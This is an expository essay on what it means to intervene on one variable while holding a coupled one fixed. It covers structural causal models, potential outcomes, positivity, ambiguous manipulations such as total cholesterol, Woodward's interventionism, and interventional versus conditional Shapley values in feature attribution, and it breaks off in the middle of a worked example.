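# Interventions on variables that never vary independently, in interpretability, reward modeling and fairness

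## What does it mean to change one variable and hold another fixed?

Researchers in medicine, economics and artificial intelligence often want to know how one variable affects an outcome while other variables stay the same. An economist may want to know the effect of another year of schooling on earnings among people of equal ability. AI researchers ask how much a single input contributed to a model's prediction, which they often measure with Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs using a rule from game theory. They test how one part of a network's internal state affects the output by activation patching, which replaces that part with its value from another run. They also ask whether graders like an answer for its length or its content. Those who study counterfactual fairness ask whether a lender would have treated an applicant the same way if the applicant had been of another race.

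In all of these cases the variables are coupled: they rarely or never change separately. Longer answers usually contain more information. The parts of a network's internal state all arise from the same input, and a person's race goes along with a neighborhood, a set of schools and a history of treatment by others. An analyst can still write down "the effect of one with the other held fixed" and often calculate a number for it. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, addresses what that number refers to and whether any observation is evidence about it.

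### Conditioning and intervening

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both are more common in hot weather. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses this example to distinguish conditioning from intervening. An analyst who conditions on low sales looks only at days when sales were low. Those days are mostly cool, so crime is low on them too. If a city intervenes by shutting the ice cream shops, sales fall on hot and cool days alike, but the weather and the crime rate stay the same. Conditioning is usually written P(Y = y | X = x), the share of cases with Y = y among those where X happens to equal x. Intervening is written P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the share of all cases that would have Y = y if someone set X to x in every case.

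A structural causal model makes the second expression precise. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors, written u. For the ice cream example:

- temperature: z = u_Z
- sales: x = f_X(z, u_X)
- crime: y = f_Y(z, u_Y)

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines do(X = x0) as replacing the equation for x with x = x0 and leaving the rest of these equations unchanged. Sales do not appear in the equation for crime, so crime keeps its old distribution whatever x0 is. The new value has to come from outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure causes both. To test whether the dial causes storms, an experimenter should set it independently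 of the pressure, for instance with a randomizing device.

Sometimes an analyst can work out the result of an intervention from records alone. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell take 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a drug. About 78% of the takers recovered, against 83% of the others. Yet among men the drug group did better (93% against 87%), and among women too (73% against 69%). Women recovered less often in general and took the drug more often, which drags down the overall figure for takers. If sex (Z) is the only thing that influences both drug-taking and recovery, the adjustment formula gives the answer:

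P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The adjustment formula averages the recovery rates for men and women, weighting each by that sex's share of the whole population. This gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does, a benefit of five percentage points.

The "if" in that argument is an assumption about causes. Had Z been blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug alters, the same adjustment would have given a wrong answer. An analyst can't determine from the table of recoveries which case holds. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves more generally that observational data virtually always leave questions about interventions unanswered.

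Holding a second variable fixed is a further intervention. When someone sets x1, whatever depends on x1 moves with it, so a question about x1 with x2 unchanged has to set both:

E(Y | do(x1 = a + 1, x2 = b)) − E(Y | do(x1 = a, x2 = b))

Here E stands for the average. This difference is the estimand of a "hold fixed" question, meaning the quantity a study sets out to measure, as distinct from the method for estimating it. Pearl classes "holding constant" as a causal concept and "controlling for" as a statistical one. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because an analyst who controls for x2 compares cases that already share a value of x2 and hopes that the comparison matches what setting x2 would have done.

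### Potential outcomes

Epidemiologists tend to use another notation for the same ideas. Each individual has an outcome under treatment, written Y^(a=1), and an outcome without it, Y^(a=0). Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate these with twenty members of Zeus's family and a heart transplant. Zeus would die with a new heart and live without one, so the transplant has an effect on him. Hera would live either way. The average treatment effect is

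E[Y^(a=1)] − E[Y^(a=0)]

and in this family it is zero, because ten of the twenty would die if all had the operation and ten would die if none did. Behind the zero, the operation would kill six people and save six others.

Only an invented table can list both outcomes for the same person. A real patient either has the operation or does not, so we see only one outcome and generally cannot learn an individual's effect from data. We can learn the average effect when the treated and untreated groups are comparable, as they are when a coin toss decides who gets treatment. P(Y^(a) = y) and P(Y = y | do(A = a)) are two notations for the same probability.

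### Support and overlap

Both the coin toss and the adjustment formula need cases to compare. The support of a dataset is the set of combinations of values that actually occur in it, and a combination outside that set is off-support. Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, is the condition that every value of the variable under study occurs at every value of the variables that stay fixed:

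Pr[A = a | L = l] > 0 for every l that occurs in the population

Suppose surgeons give a new heart to every patient in critical condition. The adjustment formula uses the death rate among untreated critical patients, but there are none. Hernán and Robins point out that the average the formula would give is then undefined, because the records contain no information about what would have happened to critical patients without a transplant.

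A cell can be empty because the combination is impossible or just rare, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show that it may not be possible to tell which from the data. In their example, a sample contains fifteen people of a certain type, all treated. It may be impossible for such people to go untreated, or they may go untreated one time in a hundred, in which case all fifteen would still be treated about 86% of the time. A larger sample will eventually include an untreated person only in the second case.

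Analysts often fill such a cell with a statistical model instead. Zivich and colleagues fit a logistic regression that assumes the two background variables do not interact, and it gives a probability of treatment for the empty group. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives nearly the same probability if each tree's final groups must hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, the forest can put the chance of going untreated at zero. The calculation then fails because it divides by zero, so whether there is an estimate at all depends on a software setting.

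### Two inputs that are always equal

The starkest failure of overlap has two inputs with the same value in every record. Imagine a clinic that dispenses two drugs only in a combined tablet, with equal doses x1 and x2, and suppose that the measured response always equals the dose. Three simple functions describe the records perfectly:

| Function | Both doses 1 | Both doses 2 | x1 = 2, x2 = 1 | Change when x1 alone rises by one |
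|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the first function only the first drug has an effect, in the second only the second drug does, and in the third both do. Any other function of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 fits the data equally well, and predicts a change of w when x1 rises by one unit and x2 is held fixed. Here w can be any number, including 7 or −3. Data from a million more tablets would not distinguish these functions, because every point would lie on the line x1 = x2, where they all agree.

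In Pearl's terms, the effect of x1 alone is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if all models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data give it the same value. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, a paper on evaluating language models that keep changing after training, give a short proof that the problem is general. Any pattern of responses on the observed combinations can be extended to two functions that differ only at one unobserved point. Both functions fit the data exactly, so only an added restriction or evidence from the missing point can distinguish them.

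*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives a sufficient restriction on the permitted class of functions: any two that agree on the support must agree everywhere. Straight lines in one variable meet this condition, because two points determine a line. Linear functions of x1 and x2 do not meet it when the inputs are always equal, because x1 − x2 is then zero in every record and adding any multiple of it leaves the fit unchanged. Extrapolation may be easier when the data lack other combinations of inputs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) works out when a model of a particular form, with the noise inside its nonlinear functions, can predict responses to combinations from training data in which each input varies only while all the others are zero.

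Now let the tablets vary a little in manufacture, so that the doses have a correlation r of 0.99. Suppose also that the response really is linear, y = β1·x1 + β2·x2 plus noise. The effect of x1 alone is β1, and it has become identifiable, since some records now contain slightly more of one drug than of the other. The variance of the usual least-squares estimate of β1 is

σ² / (n · s² · (1 − r²))

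where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of records and s² the variance of x1. Compared with uncorrelated doses, the variance is larger by the factor 1/(1 − r²). For r = 0.99 that is 1/0.0199, or about 50. The clinic would need fifty times as many records for the same precision, because only the part of x1 that x2 does not predict says anything about β1, and that part is 2% of its variance. At r = 0.999 the factor is about 500. At r = 1 the formula divides by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, stress that correlation does this only to the estimate: β1 itself keeps the same value and meaning throughout.

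The factor of 50 assumes a linear model. If both doses have a standard deviation of one, then among tablets with the same x2 the standard deviation of x1 is only about 0.14. Raising x1 by a whole unit moves it about seven of those standard deviations from the typical tablet, to a region with few records or none, so the estimate there depends on the assumed straight line. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that if a flexible method is used without that assumption, its bias, its variance or both will be large in such a region.

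### Who can answer for an unseen combination

With a trained model, we can look beyond the records, because anyone with access can run it on any input. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) mentions a dataset that gives height in both centimeters and inches. No person is 180 centimeters and 60 inches tall, but a model that takes both numbers will return a prediction for that pair, as it will for any other input outside the support of the data.

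A model's response to a combination of inputs missing from its training data depends on how it was trained. Take a linear model with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal when rescaled to the same units. Train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because the inputs are identical, each step changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and their correct total is 1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Raising x1 by one unit while holding x2 fixed then raises the output by 0.7, an amount that depends on the starting weights. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines another method, random forests, trained on two correlated inputs, where high values occur with high and low with low. Given a high value paired with a low one, each tree returns a local average from one of the two corners of the input space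 where it had data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a related pattern in larger models. In several deep-learning applications, predictors that did equally well on ordinary test data behaved differently under stress tests. So a model's output for an unseen combination reflects that particular model, and another training run with the same accuracy could have led to a different output.

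When the outcome is a human judgment, an experimenter can collect a real observation instead of extrapolating. They can write two answers with the same content and different lengths, show them to a grader, and record the preference, even if no such pair has occurred before. Hernán and Robins give an example from hiring, in which an employer reads a résumé with a photograph and decides whether to call the applicant for an interview. The relevant variable is obesity as the employer perceives it, so the biological cause of the applicant's obesity may not matter. On that reasoning, altering the photograph could stand in for changing the applicant's weight.

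Nobody can do the same with the applicant's life. How this person would have fared as a member of another race or sex is a potential outcome that no experiment can produce, because the life has already happened under the actual attribute. Any answer has to come from a structural causal model and its assumptions, and nobody can check the answer for this person against the outcome it describes. Practical impossibility alone does not make the question meaningless. Hernán and Robins note that scientists considered the effect of genetic variants on disease well enough defined before anyone could modify a gene.

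### Computable, well defined, informative

Being computable, being well defined and being informative are different properties of a quantity. A quantity is computable if some procedure returns a value for it. It is well defined if the question has a single answer, so two people who make the change as described would see the same result. It is informative if the value is relevant to what the asker wanted to know.

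A regression of heart attacks on weight gain will return a coefficient from almost any dataset, even if the effect of weight gain isn't well defined. Hernán and Robins imagine Zeus gaining 20 kilograms, in one world by exercising less and in another by eating more, and dying of a heart attack only in the first. So there is no single answer to what would happen to Zeus if he gained 20 kilograms. The combined tablet presents the opposite problem. The first drug's separate effect is well defined, because a pharmacist could make up that drug by itself, and doctors would like to know it, but it can't be estimated from the clinic's records.

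The height model's response to centimeters alone is 0.7, which is a computable and well-defined property of that model. It is the right number for an engineer who worries about a typing error in one of the two fields, but it is useless to a doctor who wants to know how being taller affects a patient's health.

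## Why can some variables not be changed one at a time?

A person's height in centimeters always matches their height in inches because an inch is 2.54 centimeters by definition. The doses of the two drugs in the combined tablet always matched too, but only because one clinic happened to dispense them together. Whether two variables can be changed separately depends on why they move together, and an analyst can't determine that from any statistical test on these datasets, because both consist of points on a straight line.

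### Four sources of coupling

Some variables are coupled only because of where the data came from. If the doses of two drugs are coupled in this way, records from a clinic that prescribes the drugs separately would break the coupling without any change to either drug.

Other couplings are causal, meaning that one variable causes the other or a third variable causes both, as hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime. Even a perfect causal coupling can be broken. A working lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on, but anyone can unscrew the bulb and leave the switch on. An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others alone, so in principle it can break any causal coupling, though it may be expensive, unethical or beyond present technology.

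Some variables cannot be changed one at a time because a definition or a mathematical identity links them. Suppose that total cholesterol is the sum of two parts, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. Nobody can raise the total while both parts stay the same. An analyst can drop one of the three quantities and let the other two vary, but the choice of which to drop changes the question. Raising LDL with HDL fixed also raises the total, whereas raising LDL with the total fixed requires an equal fall in HDL.

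The last source is constitution, where one thing is partly made up of another. A wall can't move while every brick in it stays in place. Philosophers say that a higher-level property *supervenes* on its basis if it cannot change without some change in the basis. The basis can usually change without changing the higher-level property, as when a brick is replaced and the wall stays where it was. No intervention can break a constitutive coupling either, but people can reasonably disagree about whether one exists, because constitution is a claim about what something is and not a convention like a definition. An example is the view that a history of social treatment is part of what makes a person a member of a race.

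The same pair of quantities can fall under different headings depending on what the variables describe. The two heights of a person are the same by definition. If a model takes both heights as inputs, the two input fields only happened to agree in its training data, and a typing error can make them differ. Total cholesterol is also less clear-cut than it looks. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, mentions a formula for estimating LDL that sets total cholesterol equal to HDL plus LDL plus a fifth of the triglyceride concentration. If that is right, a measured total can rise while LDL and HDL stay the same. The examples below ignore the triglyceride term.

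### One total, two diets

Changing total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease, because the total includes both LDL, which promotes the disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines use this example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* to introduce ambiguous manipulations. Manipulating a variable is ambiguous if its value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that affect the outcome.

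Take an invented risk score equal to LDL − 2·HDL, and a patient who can follow one of two diets:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 130 | 50 | 180 | 30 |
| Diet A | 105 | 55 | 160 | −5 |
| Diet B | 130 | 30 | 160 | 70 |

Both diets lower the total by 20. The risk score falls by 35 under diet A and rises by 40 under diet B.

A little algebra shows how much is left open. Let Δ be the change in the total and s the share of it that comes from LDL. LDL then changes by sΔ and HDL by (1 − s)Δ, so the score changes by

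sΔ − 2(1 − s)Δ = (3s − 2)Δ

Under diet B, s is 0 because all of the change comes from HDL. Under diet A, s is 1.25 because LDL fell by 25 while the total fell by only 20. If s is two thirds, the total can change by any amount without affecting the score. The effect of the total therefore has no single value even though the complete formula for the risk score is known, whereas the problem with the combined tablet was missing data.

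Controlling for one of the parts gives a single value for the effect of total cholesterol, but the value depends on which part is controlled for. The score equals total − 3·HDL, and it also equals 3·LDL − 2·total. The coefficient on total cholesterol is therefore 1 in a regression on the total and HDL, and −2 in a regression on the total and LDL. Both are correct, but the first is the effect of adding a unit of LDL and the second is the effect of adding a unit of HDL.

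In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and one high and one low make a medium total. The probability of heart disease is 10% if a treatment produces the medium total through high HDL and low LDL, and 80% if it does so through low HDL and high LDL. In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. About 61% of the people who already have a medium total therefore have heart disease, so conditioning on a medium total gives a rate that neither treatment would produce.

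A randomized trial doesn't solve the problem. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a trial of total cholesterol would give one of the possible answers, but its results wouldn't show that reaching the same total another way could have the opposite effect. They consider it more honest to report the whole range (10% or 80%), assign probabilities to the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell."

Their example also shows that assuming there is only one way to set a variable can lead to a false conclusion. High HDL raises the probability of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and LDL affects Disease 2. Suppose researchers measure only total cholesterol and the two diseases, then run an algorithm that infers causes from patterns of correlation. Both diseases correlate with total cholesterol but not with each other. Under this assumption, the algorithm concludes that changing total cholesterol has no effect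 on Disease 1. That is false, because a drug that raised the total by raising HDL would make Disease 1 much more likely. Without the assumption, the algorithm returns "can't tell" for the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1.

Whether the effect of an intervention is ambiguous depends on the outcome as well as the variable. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, however the total is made up. Every way of reaching a medium total then has the same effect on heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines call that effect determinate. The effect on Disease 1 still depends on how the total is reached.

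The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, which summarizes a 2017 paper by Rubenstein, presents this as a general condition on variables. The condition relates a detailed model (LDL and HDL) to a coarser one through a rule that converts the values of the first into those of the second (add the two). The coarse variable is suitable if intervening on the details and then adding them up gives the same result as adding them up and then intervening on the total. Diets A and B correspond to the same intervention on the total but lead to different risk scores, so no model that contains only the total can predict both scores correctly. The same condition applies outside medicine. A writer can lengthen an answer with new facts or with repetition, so "the effect of length" has a single value only if the grader responds to both in the same way.

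### Woodward's definition of an intervention

So far "intervention" has meant setting a variable from outside. The philosopher James Woodward gave a stricter definition in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, which Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, quotes in full. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

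1. I causes X.
2. For some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y whose path to Y does not go through X.

Suppose researchers want to know how body weight affects the heart, and assign some volunteers to an exercise program. The program lowers weight, but exercise also strengthens the heart in other ways, which violates condition 3. An intervention is called fat-handed when it changes other causes of the outcome besides its target. This fault is separate from ambiguity. Even if a treatment acts only on LDL and HDL, researchers who know only that it lowered total cholesterol can't tell how it affects risk.

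Woodward's account of causation builds on this definition. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. The account therefore needs a set in which such combinations are possible. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) calls this requirement *independent fixability*. A set of variables satisfies it if interventions could produce every combination of the values that the variables can take individually. "Could" here means that no definition, mathematical fact or part-whole relation rules out the combination, whether or not anyone has the technology to produce it.

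Variables pass this test if their coupling is accidental or causal, but not if it is due to definition or constitution. LDL, HDL and their total fail as a set of three, although LDL and HDL pass as a pair. The total and LDL do not quite pass as a pair, because a total of 100 and an LDL of 130 are each possible but together would require an impossible HDL of −30.

The test applies to a set of variables that the analyst chooses. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that whether an action counts as manipulating a variable depends on which other variables are in the description. His example is a pair of particles on a line. Pushing the first particle one unit changes its position but not the second's. If the analyst instead describes the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles, the same push changes the midpoint by half a unit and the gap by one unit.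 Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that many methods of causal inference give different results for different choices of variables, but argues that some choices are better than others.

### The exclusion argument

When constitution rules out an independent change, it is tempting to conclude that the higher-level property has no effects. Baumgartner derives that conclusion from Woodward's 2003 definitions. His target is the view that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them, and that they nevertheless cause bodily movements. Take a decision to raise an arm, the brain process on which the decision supervenes, and the movement of the arm. The argument runs as follows:

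1. The brain process causes the movement.
2. This causal path does not go through the decision, because the brain process is the basis of the decision and not a cause of it.
3. By condition 4, an intervention on the decision with respect to the movement has to be independent of the brain process.
4. The decision cannot change unless the brain process changes, so no such intervention is possible.
5. If X causes Y, an intervention on X with respect to Y must be possible. So the decision does not cause the movement.

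Leaving the brain process out of the set of variables does not help, because condition 4 covers every cause of the movement, including those the analyst has not listed.

Step 2 requires the decision and the brain process to be distinct. If they are identical, they have the same path to the movement, and the argument fails at this step. Baumgartner's opponents can't use this reply because they deny that the two are identical.

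Step 4 holds if the dependence is strict. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, construct what they consider the strongest version of the argument and then ask whether its conclusion can be avoided if the dependence is only probabilistic. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, examines Zhong's proposal that the physical variable stand for one exact brain state, which is either present or absent. Because different brain states can underlie the same decision, the decision could then change while that state stayed absent. But one of the other states would have to change along with the decision, and it too is a cause of movement, so the intervention would still violate condition 4 as Woodward originally wrote it.

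Step 5 is the most doubtful. In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner finds that Woodward's definition of a direct cause has several readings, which give different results when the required intervention is impossible. If the definition means only that Y would change if someone intervened on X, then the claim that X causes Y is trivially true when no one can intervene on X in the required way. Every variable would then cause itself, since nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself. If the definition requires the intervention to be possible, as Woodward's 2003 text suggests, the causal claim is false and step 5 holds. In 2008 Woodward wrote that a claim tied to an impossible intervention is "illegitimate or ill-defined." On that reading the claim is neither true nor false, and nothing follows about whether decisions are causes.

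The cholesterol example gives a reason to reject the reading that makes such claims false. Suppose a table has columns for LDL, HDL and heart disease, and LDL is a direct cause of disease. If someone adds a column for total cholesterol, nobody can change LDL while HDL and the total both stay fixed. On that reading, LDL would stop being a direct cause relative to the new table. But adding up two columns can't make LDL harmless, so it is more sensible to say that the effect of LDL with HDL and the total fixed is undefined rather than zero.

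Blanchard shows that the same reasoning would apply to every object with parts. Whether a gun fires depends on the states of its particles, and those particles influence the exact physical state of the victim's body. Nobody can change whether the gun fires without changing the states of some of its particles, so the steps above imply that firing a gun never causes a death. A definition with this consequence needs repair, though Blanchard thinks the result deepens the problem for Woodward's account rather than refuting Baumgartner.

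### Exempting the basis

Woodward's repair allows an intervention on a property to change the property's basis as well. The same exemption covers variables related by definition, but all other variables must still stay fixed. He holds that the standard exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what should be held fixed. Baumgartner reports two reasons for this view. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to fix both of its parts, and a researcher testing whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to hold the drug's chemistry constant while giving or withholding the drug.

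With the exemption, decisions can again count as causes of movements, and gunshots as causes of deaths. Total cholesterol also counts as a cause of heart disease, since some ways of changing the total change the risk. But this establishes only that there is an effect. The size and even the direction of the effect still depend on the diet used to change the total.

The revised definition also counts too many things as causes. Blanchard describes a court in which all three judges must vote to convict for a defendant to be found guilty. The first judge becomes nervous whenever she votes to convict, whether or not she knows the verdict. Changing her vote would change the verdict from guilty to innocent and remove her nervousness. The definition requires only that some intervention on the verdict change her nervousness, so it counts the verdict as a cause. But changing another judge's vote would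 also change the verdict, without affecting her nervousness. Changing the verdict is therefore what Spirtes and Scheines call an ambiguous manipulation.

One remedy is to require that every change in the cause come with a change in the effect. This would exclude the verdict, but Blanchard objects that it would exclude far too much else. Firing the gun might no longer count as a cause of the death, for example, because not every shot at close range kills.

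Baetu objects that if an experimental intervention changes both a mental state and its physical basis, either could have produced the observed result. Researchers normally treat such an experiment as confounded, and Baetu thinks that exempting one of the two explanations in advance does not supply the missing evidence. He cites a 1997 study by Rainville and colleagues, who used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant a painful stimulus felt to volunteers. The suggestion changed both the volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness and the activity in a part of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex. The study does not show whether the unpleasantness itself affected the brain, and Rainville and colleagues did not claim that it did.

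Baumgartner makes a related point, that no experiment could settle some causal disagreements. Suppose one theorist believes the decision and the brain process both cause the next event in the brain, while another believes only the brain process does. The two theories differ only in what would happen if the decision changed and the brain process did not, which is impossible. Under the revised definition, the first theorist is always right, so that conclusion comes from the definition rather than from data. Woodward answers that if the theories agree about the result of every possible manipulation, there is no causal difference to discover. That answer seems good enough for anyone deciding what to do.

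Baetu proposes a different way around the problem. Most biomedical experiments let background variables vary and compare two groups that start out alike and then differ only in the treatment and its consequences. If researchers assign diet A to a random half of a large group, they can learn that it lowers the risk score by 35 without fixing HDL, LDL or anything else, so they don't need to hold impossible combinations fixed. But this result applies only to diet A, and an equally sound trial of diet B would have shown the opposite. Baetu accepts that comparing similar groups cannot settle what the intervention acted on, and says that only more information about the variables can.

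### How well defined does an intervention have to be?

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán asks researchers to name the intervention before they estimate anything. In the Zeus example, gaining 20 kilograms by exercising less had different results from gaining them by eating more. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman on body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters. They argue that the outcome a person would have with a BMI of 20 is too vague, because an observational study does not record how each person came to have that BMI, and that any comparison involving this outcome is therefore also ill defined.

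Behind the demand is an assumption that statisticians call consistency. For a person whose treatment A in fact equals a, it says that

Y^(a) = Y

so the outcome we observe is the outcome that would have followed if someone had set A to a. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner, and some add formula. If a program got every mother to start, the mix of durations and methods could differ from the one among mothers who chose to, and so could the babies' weight at three months. A dataset with a single column for "started breastfeeding" offers no warning of this.

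Current teaching follows Hernán's advice. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* treats "weight loss" as too vague, since people lose weight through exercise, diet, depression, cancer and amputation. It suggests weight loss through at least 30 minutes of vigorous exercise a day instead. This is clearer, but it changes the question, because the estimated effect includes any direct effect of exercise on the heart. The estimate may be what a doctor needs when deciding whether to recommend exercise, but it reveals little about the effect of weight itself.

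*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that the demand would stop researchers from treating states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a BRCA1 gene variant as causes, although epidemiology has studied such causes successfully. The *Educational note* on types of causes adds that research on a state such as BMI looks much like research on a behavior such as exercise. A study that follows people from the age of 20 would measure both at the start and over time, adjust for confounders, and analyze both in nearly the same way.

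The similarity of method does not answer Hernán's objection, which is about what the resulting number means. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* considers the claim that obesity is responsible for 100,000 deaths a year. This implies that there would have been 100,000 fewer deaths without obesity. But the number of deaths avoided would depend on whether people had carried less fat at the waist, at the hips or both, since current evidence suggests that these changes would have different consequences. More data on BMI would not help, because BMI does not record where the fat is.

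Even so, a vague cause can be worth studying. Suppose that in one town, 60% of the people who lower their total cholesterol by 20 do it with diet A and 40% with diet B. Their risk score changes on average by 0.6·(−35) + 0.4·40, or −5. That average is meaningful for the town, and useful if the mix of diets stays the same. In a town with the opposite mix, the average is +10. Flawless studies of total cholesterol in the two towns would therefore disagree, and their disagreement would be the first sign that the total has parts worth measuring separately.

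The description of an intervention can also always be made more precise. Thirty minutes of vigorous exercise could mean running or rowing, in the morning or at night. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors' Reply* to critics, complain that Hernán's approach leaves it unclear what an intervention is and what would make one well defined. The determinate version of the cholesterol example suggests that a description is precise enough for a given outcome when the remaining ways of carrying it out would all have about the same effect. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds that the intervention must also be a suitable means of identifying the effect being studied. An exercise program could therefore be precise and still be a poor way to learn about the effect of weight, because it is fat-handed.

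Researchers can sometimes test whether the differences between methods matter. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues for testing this with weight loss. Nobody can randomize people to lose weight, only to programs that may lead to it, and every program has other effects on health. But a trial could randomly assign volunteers to several programs that work through different mechanisms. If health improved by a similar amount under all of them, researchers could reasonably credit the weight loss, since the programs would have little else in common. If the results differed, they could not tell how much of the difference came from side effects and how much from the kind of weight lost, but they would know not to report a single effect of losing weight.

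How precise an answer needs to be depends on its use. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes forward-looking questions about what will happen if someone takes an action from retrospective questions about what caused an outcome. A health service choosing between diets A and B needs to know the effect of each. A historian asking why heart disease became more common in the town can start with total cholesterol and may find out only later which part of it was responsible.

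## Should feature attribution break the correlations between inputs?

A feature attribution method divides a model's prediction for one case among the inputs, or features, that went into it. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 30% risk of default and the average risk is 10%. The method might attribute 15 of the extra 20 percentage points to missed payments and 5 to low savings. It has to compare the prediction with what the model would return without some of the inputs. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the method has to fill in substitute values. If the inputs are correlated, the two natural ways to choose those values can lead to opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

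### Shapley values

The most popular attribution methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be what a group S of players would win without the others. Players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the winnings. That amount depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. With n players, the share of player i is

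φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. With two players there are only two orders, and the shares are

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

φ2 = ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(1)]

The shares add up to v(1, 2) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty group. A player who never changes the winnings gets nothing, and two players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares. If a player's share in the sum of two games must also equal the sum of their shares in each game, Shapley's formula is the only one that meets all four conditions.

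To explain a model f, researchers treat the features as players and let v(S) be the average prediction when only the features in S are known. That average has two common definitions:

- The *interventional* value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It sets the features in S to the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, whatever the values in S are.
- The *conditional* value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It draws the other features only from people who share the applicant's values in S.

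The first breaks the correlations between the known features and the rest, and the second keeps them. If the features are independent, the two agree.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made Shapley values popular in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. They defined it with the conditional value function but computed the interventional one as an approximation, and papers still differ on which version they cite SHAP for. In 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* cited their paper for the conditional version, which it called standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* cited the same paper for the interventional version, which it called the most common.

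### A model that ignores one input

Suppose a model has two normally distributed features, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model returns x1 and does not use x2. We want to explain why it predicts 1 for the input (1, 1) when its average prediction is 0.

The two methods differ only in v(2), the average prediction when x2 is known to be 1. The interventional method draws x1 from the whole population, where x1 averages 0, while the conditional method draws it from cases with x2 = 1, where it averages 0.9.

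| | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The conditional shares are ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 and ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45. So the conditional method gives almost half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives a general formula for linear models with two such features. By that formula, the unused feature's share in this example is half the correlation, so it would reach 0.5 if the features were always equal. Shapley's rule that a useless player gets nothing still holds, because the rule applies to v, and learning x2 changes the expected prediction.

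### Two models that agree on every real input

Now suppose that the two features are always equal, like the doses in the combined tablet, and that the model returns

f(x1, x2) = x1 + k·max(0, x1 − x2)

On every real input the second term is zero, so the model returns x1 whatever the number k is. The interventional method, however, also runs the model on inputs where the features differ. Let Z be a draw from the standard normal distribution. Then

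- v(∅) = 0, because the method draws both features together and they are equal
- v(1) = 1 + k·E[max(0, 1 − Z)] ≈ 1 + 1.083k
- v(2) = k·E[max(0, Z − 1)] ≈ 0.083k
- v(1, 2) = 1

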